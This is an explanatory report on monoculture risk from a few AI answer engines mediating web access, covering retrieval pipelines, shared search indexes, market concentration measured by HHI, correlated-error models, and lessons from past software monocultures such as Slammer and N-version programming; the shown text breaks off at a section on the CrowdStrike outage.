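# Monoculture risk when a few AI systems mediate access to web information

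## What does it mean for a few AI systems to mediate the web?

An answer engine searches the web and answers questions in writing, usually with links to some of the pages it used. ChatGPT with search, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot all work this way. When much of the public gets its web information through a few such systems, one flaw can reach many people at once. This condition is usually called monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of genetically identical plants.

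People have long reached web content through intermediaries. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) traces these intermediaries from the domain name system, which turns site names into network addresses, through search engines and social media to AI. It distinguishes answer engines from chatbots that reply only from what they learned in training, and from agents that also book or buy things for the user. Answer engines are already in everyday use. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults by the consumer organisation Which?, 51% said they used AI to search the web, and nearly half of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent.

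### From question to answer

Suppose a traveller in Britain asks whether a delayed or cancelled flight entitles them to compensation. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that an airline can cite "extraordinary circumstances" but has to prove them, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have done more to get the passenger there on time.

Before an answer engine searches the web, a language model usually rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher's question about cancer drugs that target CCR8, which becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". ChatGPT may send narrower queries after reading the first results, and it may add the user's approximate location or facts from saved memories. Google's version, which it calls query fan-out, turns a question about a weedy lawn into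 parallel searches on herbicides, weeding without chemicals and prevention. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser while it answered 80 questions, twenty times each, with two of its faster models. In the runs where they could see the queries, ChatGPT never searched for the question exactly as typed.

The queries go to a search index, the stored copy of web pages that a search system uses to find results. AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index as ordinary Google searches. The engine ranks the results and drops most of them. With the GPT-5.5 Instant model, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages per answer, of which six or seven were cited. On a smaller set of questions, a slower "Thinking" setting issued nearly twelve queries, gathered 74 pages and cited eight per answer.

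Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found a steeper cut from pages consulted to pages cited. They put 651 questions about US home internet to a smaller ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface, and it consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. The model cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. All 22,315 cited pages had come up in its own search, so a page that the search misses has no chance of being cited, however good it is. The sample code in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also narrows the pool, from 200 candidate passages to eight. Sending several rewritten queries widens the pool, but *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites tests in which re-ranking and the limit on how much text the model can take in eliminated the gain.

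Finally, a language model reads the surviving passages and writes an answer with citations, but the cited pages do not support everything in it. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT brought up a brand the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand in 46% of cases; the name came from the model's training. A compensation rule in the traveller's answer could also come from training.

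A list of links leaves much of the work of comparing sources to the reader. The traveller would see the regulator's page and perhaps those of an airline, a claims company and a consumer group, which have different interests in how the rule is interpreted. Someone who opens two of them may notice that they disagree. An answer engine compares the sources before the user sees anything, and replaces the list with what *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong et al., 2026) calls a "cited synthesis".

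Microsoft, which builds these systems, describes the same change. *Grounding at scale*, its engineering post from June 2026, says that an imperfect ranking can still succeed in classic search because users can inspect the results and make up for its mistakes. In an answer engine, missing or stale pages cause reasoning errors. An earlier Microsoft post, covered by Search Engine Journal, warned that early retrieval errors compound "in ways that no human reviewer would catch in real time".

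The contrast is one of degree, since AI Overviews usually sit above an ordinary list of results, and Google says its AI features show a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic search. But links are a check only if people open them, and the Pew Research Center found that just 1% of Google users who saw an AI Overview clicked a link inside it, as reported in *Answer Engines Redefine Search* in Communications of the ACM.

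### Five layers behind an answer

Users often can't tell from an answer engine's brand which companies helped produce an answer. When Yahoo launched its answer engine, Yahoo Scout, in January 2026, it built the product itself but used Anthropic for the main language model and Microsoft's Bing for web results (Yahoo, 2026). Those three layers depend on two more, the websites that publish the pages and the hosting and network services that keep both the sites and the engine reachable. A fault in any of the five can spoil the user's answer, but the symptoms depend on which layer fails.

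| Layer | What it supplies | A possible fault | What the traveller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The app, its settings, its estimate of the user's location | The app places a traveller who uses a VPN in the United States | A fluent answer about American rules |
| Model | Rewritten queries and the text of the answer | The model misreads a correct page | A wrong answer with a sound citation |
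| Search index | Stored copies of web pages | The index holds last year's version of the rule, or stops responding | An out-of-date answer, or an error message |
| Web sources | The pages themselves | Several sites repeat the same mistake | A wrong answer whose citations all support it |
| Hosting and network | Name lookup, delivery of pages, servers | The regulator's site blocks the engine's crawler, or the engine's own servers go down | An answer from lesser sites with no sign of a gap, or nothing at all |

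Most of these have real counterparts. When researchers at Which? tested six AI tools, Copilot listed Which? as a source on one travel question but did not follow its advice, which is a fault at the model layer. When asked about the best time to book flights, AI Overviews relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. At the network layer, OpenAI advises site owners to confirm that their host or content delivery network (a service that delivers pages from machines near the user) lets its crawler through. A wrong setting there can keep a site out of ChatGPT's results without readers knowing it is missing.

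The index layer produced the most visible failure. Bing went down at around 1:30 a.m. US Eastern time on 23 May 2024, and Search Engine Land reported that Copilot, ChatGPT's internet search, and the search engines DuckDuckGo and Ecosia failed with it. According to press reports in Slashdot's *Thursday's Bing API Outage Took Down DuckDuckGo, Copilot, and ChatGPT Search*, Copilot users saw a loading loop, ChatGPT users saw an error message, and DuckDuckGo and Ecosia were only starting to come back at about 10:30. People can see that an outage like this has happened and look elsewhere, but they have no reason to do so when they get a confident wrong answer.

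### Concentration and shared failure

The Bing outage is an example of common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a source. Correlated errors are a broader category, in which two engines are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce. If each is wrong on 1% of questions and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question in 10,000, so a rate of one in 500 would suggest a connection. Engines that share nothing can still have correlated errors, because some rules are confusing and any system that reads about them is liable to make the same mistake.

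Monoculture is the state in which many users depend on the same or very similar systems, so one flaw can affect them all. In a polyculture, the systems differ and fail separately. The concern with monoculture is systemic risk, the risk of losses that hit a large part of a system at once.

None of these terms describes market share. A market can look diverse while its products share a layer. Microsoft states that its retrieval service, which relies on Bing's crawling and indexing, powers Copilot, ChatGPT and "most of the world's major AI assistants". Microsoft made this claim at a product launch, but OpenAI confirms that searches from its enterprise and education customers may go to Bing. The sharing is also partial. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki infers from labels in ChatGPT's data stream and from OpenAI's job advertisements that ChatGPT now combines its own index with at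 least eight outside sources, including Google and Microsoft results. Rudzki works for a company that sells monitoring of AI search, and the evidence is indirect, but it counts against treating ChatGPT as just a new interface to Bing.

Conversely, one company's products can disagree. Google says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and will show different responses and links. Laughlin found "at times striking" differences in accuracy between AI Overviews and Google's Gemini chatbot, with AI Overviews better on law and health and Gemini better on money and travel. Combining the two in one market share figure would overstate how similar their failures are.

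When Which? tested six AI tools from five companies, all six wrongly suggested that an airline had to be at fault before it owed compensation. Other errors about flight disruption were not shared. Copilot said passengers would get a full refund in every case, and Meta AI got both the time limits and the amounts wrong. The testers also asked how to invest a £25,000 allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account whose real limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. The shared mistake about airline compensation could have come from similar models, the same web pages or a badly explained rule, and one question is not enough to identify the cause.

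### Ten engines or one

To see what concentration changes, suppose ten engines each serve a tenth of the public, and each is wrong on 1% of questions, independently of the others. On average, 1% of users get a wrong answer to each question. The probability that all ten engines are wrong on the same question is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At a billion different questions a day, that would happen about once in 270 million years.

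If a single engine that is also wrong on 1% of questions replaced the ten engines, the average user would be no worse off, but everybody would be misled on that 1%.

In the case between these, ten brands share an index. Suppose the index causes all ten engines to answer the same 0.5% of questions wrongly, and each engine makes enough other errors to bring its total error rate to 1%.

| | Ten independent engines | Ten engines, partly shared index | One engine |
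|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misled | 90.4% of questions | 94.6% | 99% |
| A tenth of users misled | 9.1% | 4.8% | never |
| Two to nine tenths misled | 0.4% | 0.1% | never |
| Everybody misled | practically never | 0.5% | 1% |
| Average share of users misled | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row is a point in favour of concentration: with one engine, far fewer questions mislead anybody. The fourth row is the price. For *n* equally used engines with error rate *p* and a correlation ρ between the errors of any two, the variance of the share of users misled is

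p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

If the engines' errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and adding engines reduces the variance, but if the errors are identical, ρ is one and adding engines has no effect on it. In the shared-index case, ρ is about 0.5 and the standard deviation is 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for independent engines and 9.9 for a single engine. Adding more brands on the same index would not bring it below 7.

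Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. If a traveller gets a wrong answer and tries another engine, the second answer will also be wrong one time in a hundred if the engines are independent, and about one time in two if they use the same index.

Errors concentrated on one question make the worst case worse, but whether they do more total harm than scattered errors depends on the subject. Passengers who mistakenly drop valid claims lose the same total either way. But a false report that a bank is about to fail does more damage when all the depositors read it on the same morning.

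The calculation assumes that an engine gives every user the same answer, which real engines do not. Chen and Koudas found that two ChatGPT runs of one question on the same day had only 15% of their cited pages in common. If every reply were an independent draw with a 1% chance of error, even a single engine would mislead about 1% of its users on each question and practically never all of them, so the last column of the table is an upper limit. How close a real engine comes to that limit depends on whether different pages lead to different claims, and often they may not. In the ChatGPT traces that Jiang and colleagues collected, two runs with GPT-5.5 Instant had 29% of their candidate pages in common but 40% of the websites, because the engine kept returning to the same sites through different pages. Chen and Koudas also found that, when comparing two brands, roughly four out of five answers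 to a given question named the same brand first.

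## How concentrated is access to web information?

OpenAI and Google each reach more than a billion people with AI products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*). A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its Gemini chatbot app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google had claimed in July that AI Mode, the conversational side of its search engine, had more than a billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

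ChatGPT's lead over the Gemini app is wider than 1.2 to 1 suggests, because the ChatGPT figure is weekly and the Gemini figure is monthly. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals. Neither figure shows how many of these people wanted something from the web.

### Users, sessions and prompts

InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026) compares chatbots using end-of-May 2026 figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. ChatGPT had just over 1.1 billion monthly users and 46.4% of the market, Gemini had 662 million and 27.7%, and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million and 10.3%. Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each had at most 5%. ChatGPT had held more than half of the market in January, but in June it was reported to have lost its majority for the first time.

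Dividing each app's user count by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time. The shares are therefore fractions of the apps' combined user count, in which a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. ChatGPT's share can fall because its users install a second app, even if none of them leaves. Its own audience was growing. CTV News reported that OpenAI went from 900 million weekly users in late February to more than a billion active users later in the year.

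ChatGPT looks far more dominant when measured by activity than by number of users. In early 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long in it as in all its rivals combined. By Sensor Tower's count, it had only about 1.7 times as many monthly users as Gemini. OpenAI had an interest in choosing flattering measures, but the difference could also arise if many people open Gemini occasionally and ChatGPT every day.

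*AI Now Commands 56% Of Search Volume Worldwide, Study Finds* (2026) gives ChatGPT an even larger share, 89% of 45 billion monthly AI sessions worldwide. The web analytics firm Similarweb counted only 9.5 billion monthly visits to AI sites, according to *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the difference comes from mobile apps, which account for 83% of the sessions in the first count. That leaves roughly 7.7 billion sessions on the web, not far from Similarweb's total.

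Comscore, an audience measurement company, measures the use of AI assistants by counting prompts. In its US data for June 2026, which cover seven assistants, ChatGPT received 50% of prompts, down from 70% in January, and Gemini received 30%, up from 17%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error.

### What counts as a search

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said at a dinner on 2 November 2026 that its "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as counting every question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Ehsan quotes a broader definition from Fry, anything that people would traditionally have taken to a search engine, which could include questions that ChatGPT answers from its training. Fry did not give a figure for Google's volume or say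 what period or region the comparison covered.

Most outside estimates start by comparing ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025 with Google's roughly 13.7 billion daily searches. The raw ratio is 18%, but many prompts ask for code or a rewritten email. Stox, of the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, judged that 65% of the prompts resemble Google searches, which lowers the ratio to 12%. Peec AI, a company that sells data on AI search, counted only the 24% that a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers had classed as information-seeking, and got 4.3%. The two estimates differ about threefold almost entirely because they define a search differently.

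The widely quoted figure of 0.6% is based on clicks. By Stox's count, Google sends websites 190 times as much traffic as ChatGPT does. Clicks matter to publishers, but they are a poor measure of how many people depend on an answer engine, because a reader who is satisfied with the answer doesn't click.

Fry's figure of one fifth is hard to reconcile with the older data. A fifth of 13.7 billion is 2.7 billion searches a day, more than all of ChatGPT's daily prompts in July 2025. The marketing-software firm Semrush found that ChatGPT searched the web on 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*. At that rate, 2.7 billion searches would take almost eight billion prompts a day, or six to seven per weekly user. Either people now use ChatGPT far more than they did, or it searches the web for a larger share of prompts,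 or Fry's count includes prompts that ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

The second possibility is plausible because how often ChatGPT searches depends on how OpenAI sets up its models. According to MediaPost, the share of ChatGPT sessions with search ranged from 15% to 66.3% during the period Semrush studied, October 2024 to February 2026. A new model could double ChatGPT's search volume without any change in what people ask.

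Google's own search volume is also mixed, since some searches return a written answer and others only links. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). Estimates for AI Overviews are much further apart. UCLA Anderson Review puts them on about a fifth of results pages, while Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Clear 60%* reports them on 60% of US results in November 2025. Xponent21 is a marketing agency, and such counts depend heavily on which searches are sampled, because AI Overviews appear mostly on informational questions and seldom when someone types the name of a site.

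### Chatbots or all web search?

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market, with shares expressed as percentages. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated; the 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500.

For chatbots, Sensor Tower's three largest shares give

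46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026.

The remaining 15.6% of the market adds at most 75 points to the HHI, since no other app has more than 5%. Replacing Sensor Tower's count of 662 million Gemini users with Alphabet's July figure of 950 million lowers ChatGPT's share to 41% and raises Gemini's to 36%, but the HHI stays at about 3,100.

If the market is all web search, it includes Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, the 1.2 billion that PPC Land gives for Bing, and ChatGPT's search-like prompts, which Stox estimates at about 1.6 billion a day. Google then has 83%, ChatGPT 10% and Bing 7%, for an HHI of about 7,000. The "close to 1 billion" monthly queries that Fortune reported for Perplexity come to only 0.2% of the total. Stox's estimate puts ChatGPT's search-like prompts at 12% of Google's searches; using Fry's figure of one-fifth instead lowers the HHI to 6,300. If Bing's share is nearer 3%,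 as Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said at Google's antitrust trial in 2023, the HHI rises to about 7,600.

| Market | Unit | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, worldwide, May 2026 | Monthly users | ChatGPT, 46% | 3,000–3,100 |
| Chatbots, US, June 2026 | Prompts | ChatGPT, 50% | 3,500–3,800 |
| Chatbots, early 2026 | Time spent | ChatGPT, 80% | 6,400–6,800 |
| Chatbots, worldwide | Sessions | ChatGPT, 89% | 7,900–8,000 |
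| All web search, ChatGPT at 12% of Google | Queries | Google, 83% | 7,000 |
| All web search, ChatGPT at 20% of Google | Queries | Google, 78% | 6,300 |

All of these are far above 1,800, so concentration is high however the market is defined, but the leader depends on the definition.

The most relevant market for monoculture in answer engines is written answers based on a web search. Nobody publishes shares of this market, but a rough calculation is possible. If AI Overviews appear on a fifth of Google's results pages, Google shows about 2.7 billion of them a day. ChatGPT, searching on 34.5% of 2.5 billion prompts, produces about 0.9 billion answers from the web. Google's share is then 76% and the HHI is 6,400. If AI Overviews appeared on 60% of results pages worldwide, the figure for the US, Google would have about 90% and the HHI would be 8,300. If they appeared on a fifth of pages and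 ChatGPT's volume were as high as Fry says, the two companies would have equal shares and the HHI would be 5,000. The inputs come from different dates, and users may not read a summary that appears above a list of links. Still, Google matches or leads OpenAI in all three estimates, although most people associate AI answers with ChatGPT.

The HHI also has a direct use in estimating shared failure. Divided by 10,000, it is the probability that two randomly chosen uses went to the same product. Call this *H*. Putting *H* in place of 1/*n* extends the earlier formula for the variance of the share of users misled to engines of unequal size:

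p(1 − p) × [H + (1 − H)ρ].

The chatbot market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 3,060, which makes it as concentrated as a market split equally among just over three chatbots. The search market is more concentrated, equivalent to about one and a half equal-sized search engines.

| Error rate of 1% | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | Errors partly shared (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal engines | 3.1 points | 7.4 points |
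| Chatbot market (HHI 3,060) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| All web search (HHI 7,000) | 8.3 | 9.2 |

The entries are standard deviations in percentage points. They are again upper limits, because real engines vary their answers. A chatbot market whose products share half their errors is almost as exposed as a search market in which Google has an 83% share and errors are unrelated.

### More chatbots, and people who use several

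The chatbot market is quickly becoming less concentrated. The HHI for Comscore's US prompt shares fell from 5,200–5,400 in January 2026 to 3,500–3,800 in June. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes ChatGPT's decline to consumers who tried competing products and began using them regularly. Similarweb's visit data show the same trend, with Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity all growing fast. Constantin writes that a year earlier, AI search was "basically one product".

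Much of the share ChatGPT lost went to Google, which already dominates search. ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell 20 percentage points between January and June, while Gemini's rose 13. When people move from ChatGPT to Gemini, the chatbot market becomes more even, but Google's share of everything people look up increases. Google's search business is not shrinking either. Ehsan quotes Pichai as saying in October that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

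Many people also use more than one system. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, as Southern (2026) reports in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. This is the best evidence against the view that the public depends on a single system. If ChatGPT went down, nearly all its users would have an alternative they already know.

The habit of using both ChatGPT and Google offers less protection against a wrong answer, because people who use ChatGPT for travel questions and Google for shopping never compare the two on the same question. No published figure measures how often people check ChatGPT's answers on Google. The closest is Semrush's finding that just over 20% of the clicks leading out of ChatGPT go to Google. Peec AI estimates that about 5% of searches on AI-answer services lead to a click, so perhaps one ChatGPT search in a hundred leads to a click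 through to Google. The true rate of checking must be higher, since people can also open Google in another tab.

### The indexes and models behind the brands

The benefit of a second engine depends on what it shares with the first. The table below shows what companies and reporters have made public about the major products.

| Product | Search index | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google's | Google's Gemini models, which vary by feature and plan |
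| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own, plus outside sources that include Bing and, reportedly, Google | OpenAI's GPT models |
| Copilot | Bing | OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 |
| Yahoo Scout | Bing | Anthropic's Claude |
| Perplexity | Its own | Its own models and several licensed ones |
| Claude | Brave Search, according to Anthropic's list of suppliers in March 2025 | Anthropic's Claude models |

Google's products are the simplest case because one company owns both layers, but "Gemini" still covers several models. Since 9 October 2026, free accounts in the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Consumers need a paid plan to use the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, both in the app and in AI Mode. Two people who ask Google's AI the same question can therefore get answers from models of very different ability.

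ChatGPT is the most important case and the least clear. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge, describes ChatGPT's search as probably relying largely on Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index, and mentions speculation that OpenAI sends some queries to Google. Search Engine Roundtable provides firmer signs of a link to Google. In August 2025 it covered a report that ChatGPT was using SerpApi, a company that collects and resells Google's results, and that October it reported that OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, had launched with search powered by Google. Both reports are more than a year old, but they fit Rudzki's evidence that ChatGPT mixes Google and Microsoft results with its own. Some of the 95% who use both ChatGPT and Google may therefore be getting results from Google's index in both places.

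On 11 August 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs, the interfaces through which outside developers had bought raw Bing results. It pointed them to Grounding with Bing Search, an Azure cloud service that passes search results to a language model without giving developers the raw results. Large partners with their own contracts, such as DuckDuckGo, kept their access. Small firms that wanted to re-rank Bing's results or blend them with another index had to accept Microsoft's processed version or find another supplier. The change may have pushed some developers towards other indexes, which would add variety, but it also made it harder to build an independent product on Bing.

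Licensing hides concentration at the model layer as well. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of AI models, including those for a new version of Siri, would be based on Gemini. A count of Gemini app users would miss anyone who reaches Google's technology through Siri. Similarly, Claude's 10% share of the chatbot market excludes Yahoo Scout's users, and ChatGPT's 46% excludes Copilot's.

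OpenAI has not published what share of ChatGPT's searches each source handles, or whether it differs between free and paying users. That share could considerably change measured concentration, because when two products with market shares *a* and *b* depend on the same index, the HHI measured by index exceeds the HHI measured by brand by 2*ab*. If ChatGPT took all its results from Google, the chatbot market's HHI would rise from about 3,100 to 5,600, and that of all web search from 7,000 to 8,650. If it took them all from Bing, the search figure would rise only to about 7,200. If it used only its own index, neither figure would change. ChatGPT's actual mix lies between these cases and may vary from one question to the next.

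## What did shared software teach about shared failure?

Security researchers had much the same argument about Microsoft Windows more than twenty years ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called Windows a monoculture and a danger to the countries that relied on it. It cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the US in 2002, and another that put its share above 97%. Either figure means an HHI above 8,800, so personal computing was even more concentrated than web search is now.

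An attacker who finds a flaw in code that nearly every computer runs can write a worm, a program that breaks into one machine and uses it to attack others. The worm spreads easily because the next machine probably runs the same code. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure. Spare computers are a cheap defence against random faults such as a broken disk, but a worm can break into the spares too. Geer and colleagues recommended running different kinds of machines as protection.

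Users could not easily switch to another system, because Microsoft tied its applications closely to Windows and anyone whose colleagues exchanged Office documents needed Office. Geer and colleagues therefore did not expect the market to restore variety. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, and to limit any one operating system to half of the machines in government or in a critical industry.

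The trade association that published the report had Microsoft competitors among its members, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003). Geer left the security firm @Stake the day before publication, and the firm said the report's opinions did not match its own. The publisher's interest is a reason to check the argument against events, and a worm from January 2003 provides a good test.

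### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a bug in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and fit in a single network packet. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

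In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team gave a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, although the worm slowed down as its own traffic clogged the network. That traffic did most of the damage. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, had trouble with their data-entry terminals. Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had already infected almost every vulnerable machine.

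Slammer is strong evidence that a shared flaw can be exploited faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence about the role of market share. It could infect only machines with SQL Server or a related Microsoft database engine, a small share of Windows machines. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm this fast could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, which made less popular software worth attacking too. Many people who lost their connections had no vulnerable software themselves but were on the same network as a machine that did.

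By 2010, Geer's co-author Schneier had partly changed his mind. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system have different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. (Slammer's 90% is a share of only the machines still open to attack, so the two findings don't conflict.) Schneier also argued that running two systems costs more than running one and is little safer. He compared this with potato farming in South America, where farmers protect their crops by growing hundreds of varieties. This is a serious objection to the 50% limit, because a single flaw could still hit half the computers in an industry.

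### Attacks that variety does not stop

A US Air Force plan to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers prompted a more systematic reply. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on the plan in October 2007. In the workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), they sorted attacks by the weakness that lets the attacker in.

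| Attack | What it exploits | Identical machines | A mix of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a machine | Safer, because experts can lock down one standard set-up | Weaker, because some machine is probably set up wrongly |
| Technology | Bugs in the software | Weaker, because one bug exposes every machine | Safer, because one bug exposes only some |
| Trust | Machines' trust in others on their network | Only one set of bugs offers a way in | Weaker, because the attacker can pick the easiest way in |

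The participants believed that attackers most often got in through configuration mistakes, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead. But they had no data on how common each type of attack was, and they expected attackers to turn to software bugs once the easy mistakes were gone.

The trust row is the least intuitive. Suppose two operating systems each have an independent 10% chance of a usable bug in a given year. A network that runs only one of them has a 10% chance of being open to attack. If half the machines run each system, the chance that both halves are open falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one is open rises to 19%. When the halves trust each other, an attacker who gets into one can often take the other too, so the mix nearly doubles the risk.

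For software bugs, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended artificial diversity, which means making copies of the same program differ in ways that users never see. Many attacks send a program to a memory address where the attacker expects to find useful code. Windows Vista could arrange the operating system's memory at random, so the address that worked on one machine was wrong on the next. An attack that uses the wrong address usually crashes the program after a few instructions. Every machine still runs the same product, with the same training and updates. The paper concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is "a very sensible defense".

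Geer felt "total vindication" over Microsoft's plans for Vista, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Microsoft had accepted that identical machines were a weakness, but had found a partial remedy that did not reduce its market share.

Randomisation works only with some probability, and it turns break-ins into crashes, which does not help much when a computer has to keep running. It also does not fix a mistake in what the program is meant to do, because it changes where the instructions are stored but not what they do.

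### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Using different products protects people only if the products fail on different occasions. Designers of safety-critical software have relied on programs failing differently in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

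Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, a task that came from an aerospace company. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

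The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 127 joint failures, a tenth as many.

The published counts imply that the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests and the average pair failed together about 13 times. A second program therefore reduced failures more than fiftyfold, compared with almost two-thousandfold if the failures had been independent. Variety still helped a great deal, but anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the pair's reliability by a factor of about 36.

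Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, since they appeared in programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one program failed to handle one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

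The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded only that N-version programming can help, but by less than the independence assumption implies. Interest has revived now that language models make extra versions easy to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). How much those versions help will depend on how often language models make the same mistakes.

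### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple model for shared failures. As Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures*, it splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part with a common cause:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), with β = λ(common) / λ.

The beta factor, β, is therefore the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If *n* systems each fail with probability *p*, the probability that they all fail together is approximately

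βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

If three systems each fail 1% of the time and β = 30%, a common cause makes all three fail together 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3%, of the time. The chance that all three fail for separate reasons is 0.007³, about one in three million, which is too small to matter. The three systems therefore fail together about 3,000 times in a million, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

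| β | Two systems | Three systems | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | practically never |
| 5% | 590 | 501 | 500 |
| 15% | 1,572 | 1,501 | 1,500 |
| 30% | 3,049 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The entries are joint failures per million, for systems that each fail 1% of the time. Once β reaches 5%, a third system adds little protection and the next seven add almost none. Halving β roughly halves joint failures. For rare failures, β nearly equals ρ, the correlation that determines how unevenly errors fall on the users of several answer engines. For ten engines, β is 50% if half of each engine's errors come from an index that all ten share.

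Industrial equipment usually has a β below 30%, but higher than its designers have assumed. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the component. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and similar equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 handbook.

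The model assumes that a common cause disables every system at once, but real common causes often disable only some. None of Knight and Leveson's million tests made more than eight of the 27 programs fail. When some faults affect only a few systems, a β estimated from pairs will overstate the chance that all the systems fail together.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Rausand distinguishes a failure's root cause, which explains why one component failed, from its coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. In the CrowdStrike outage, the root cause was a small programming error, and the coupling factor was an update system built to protect its users.

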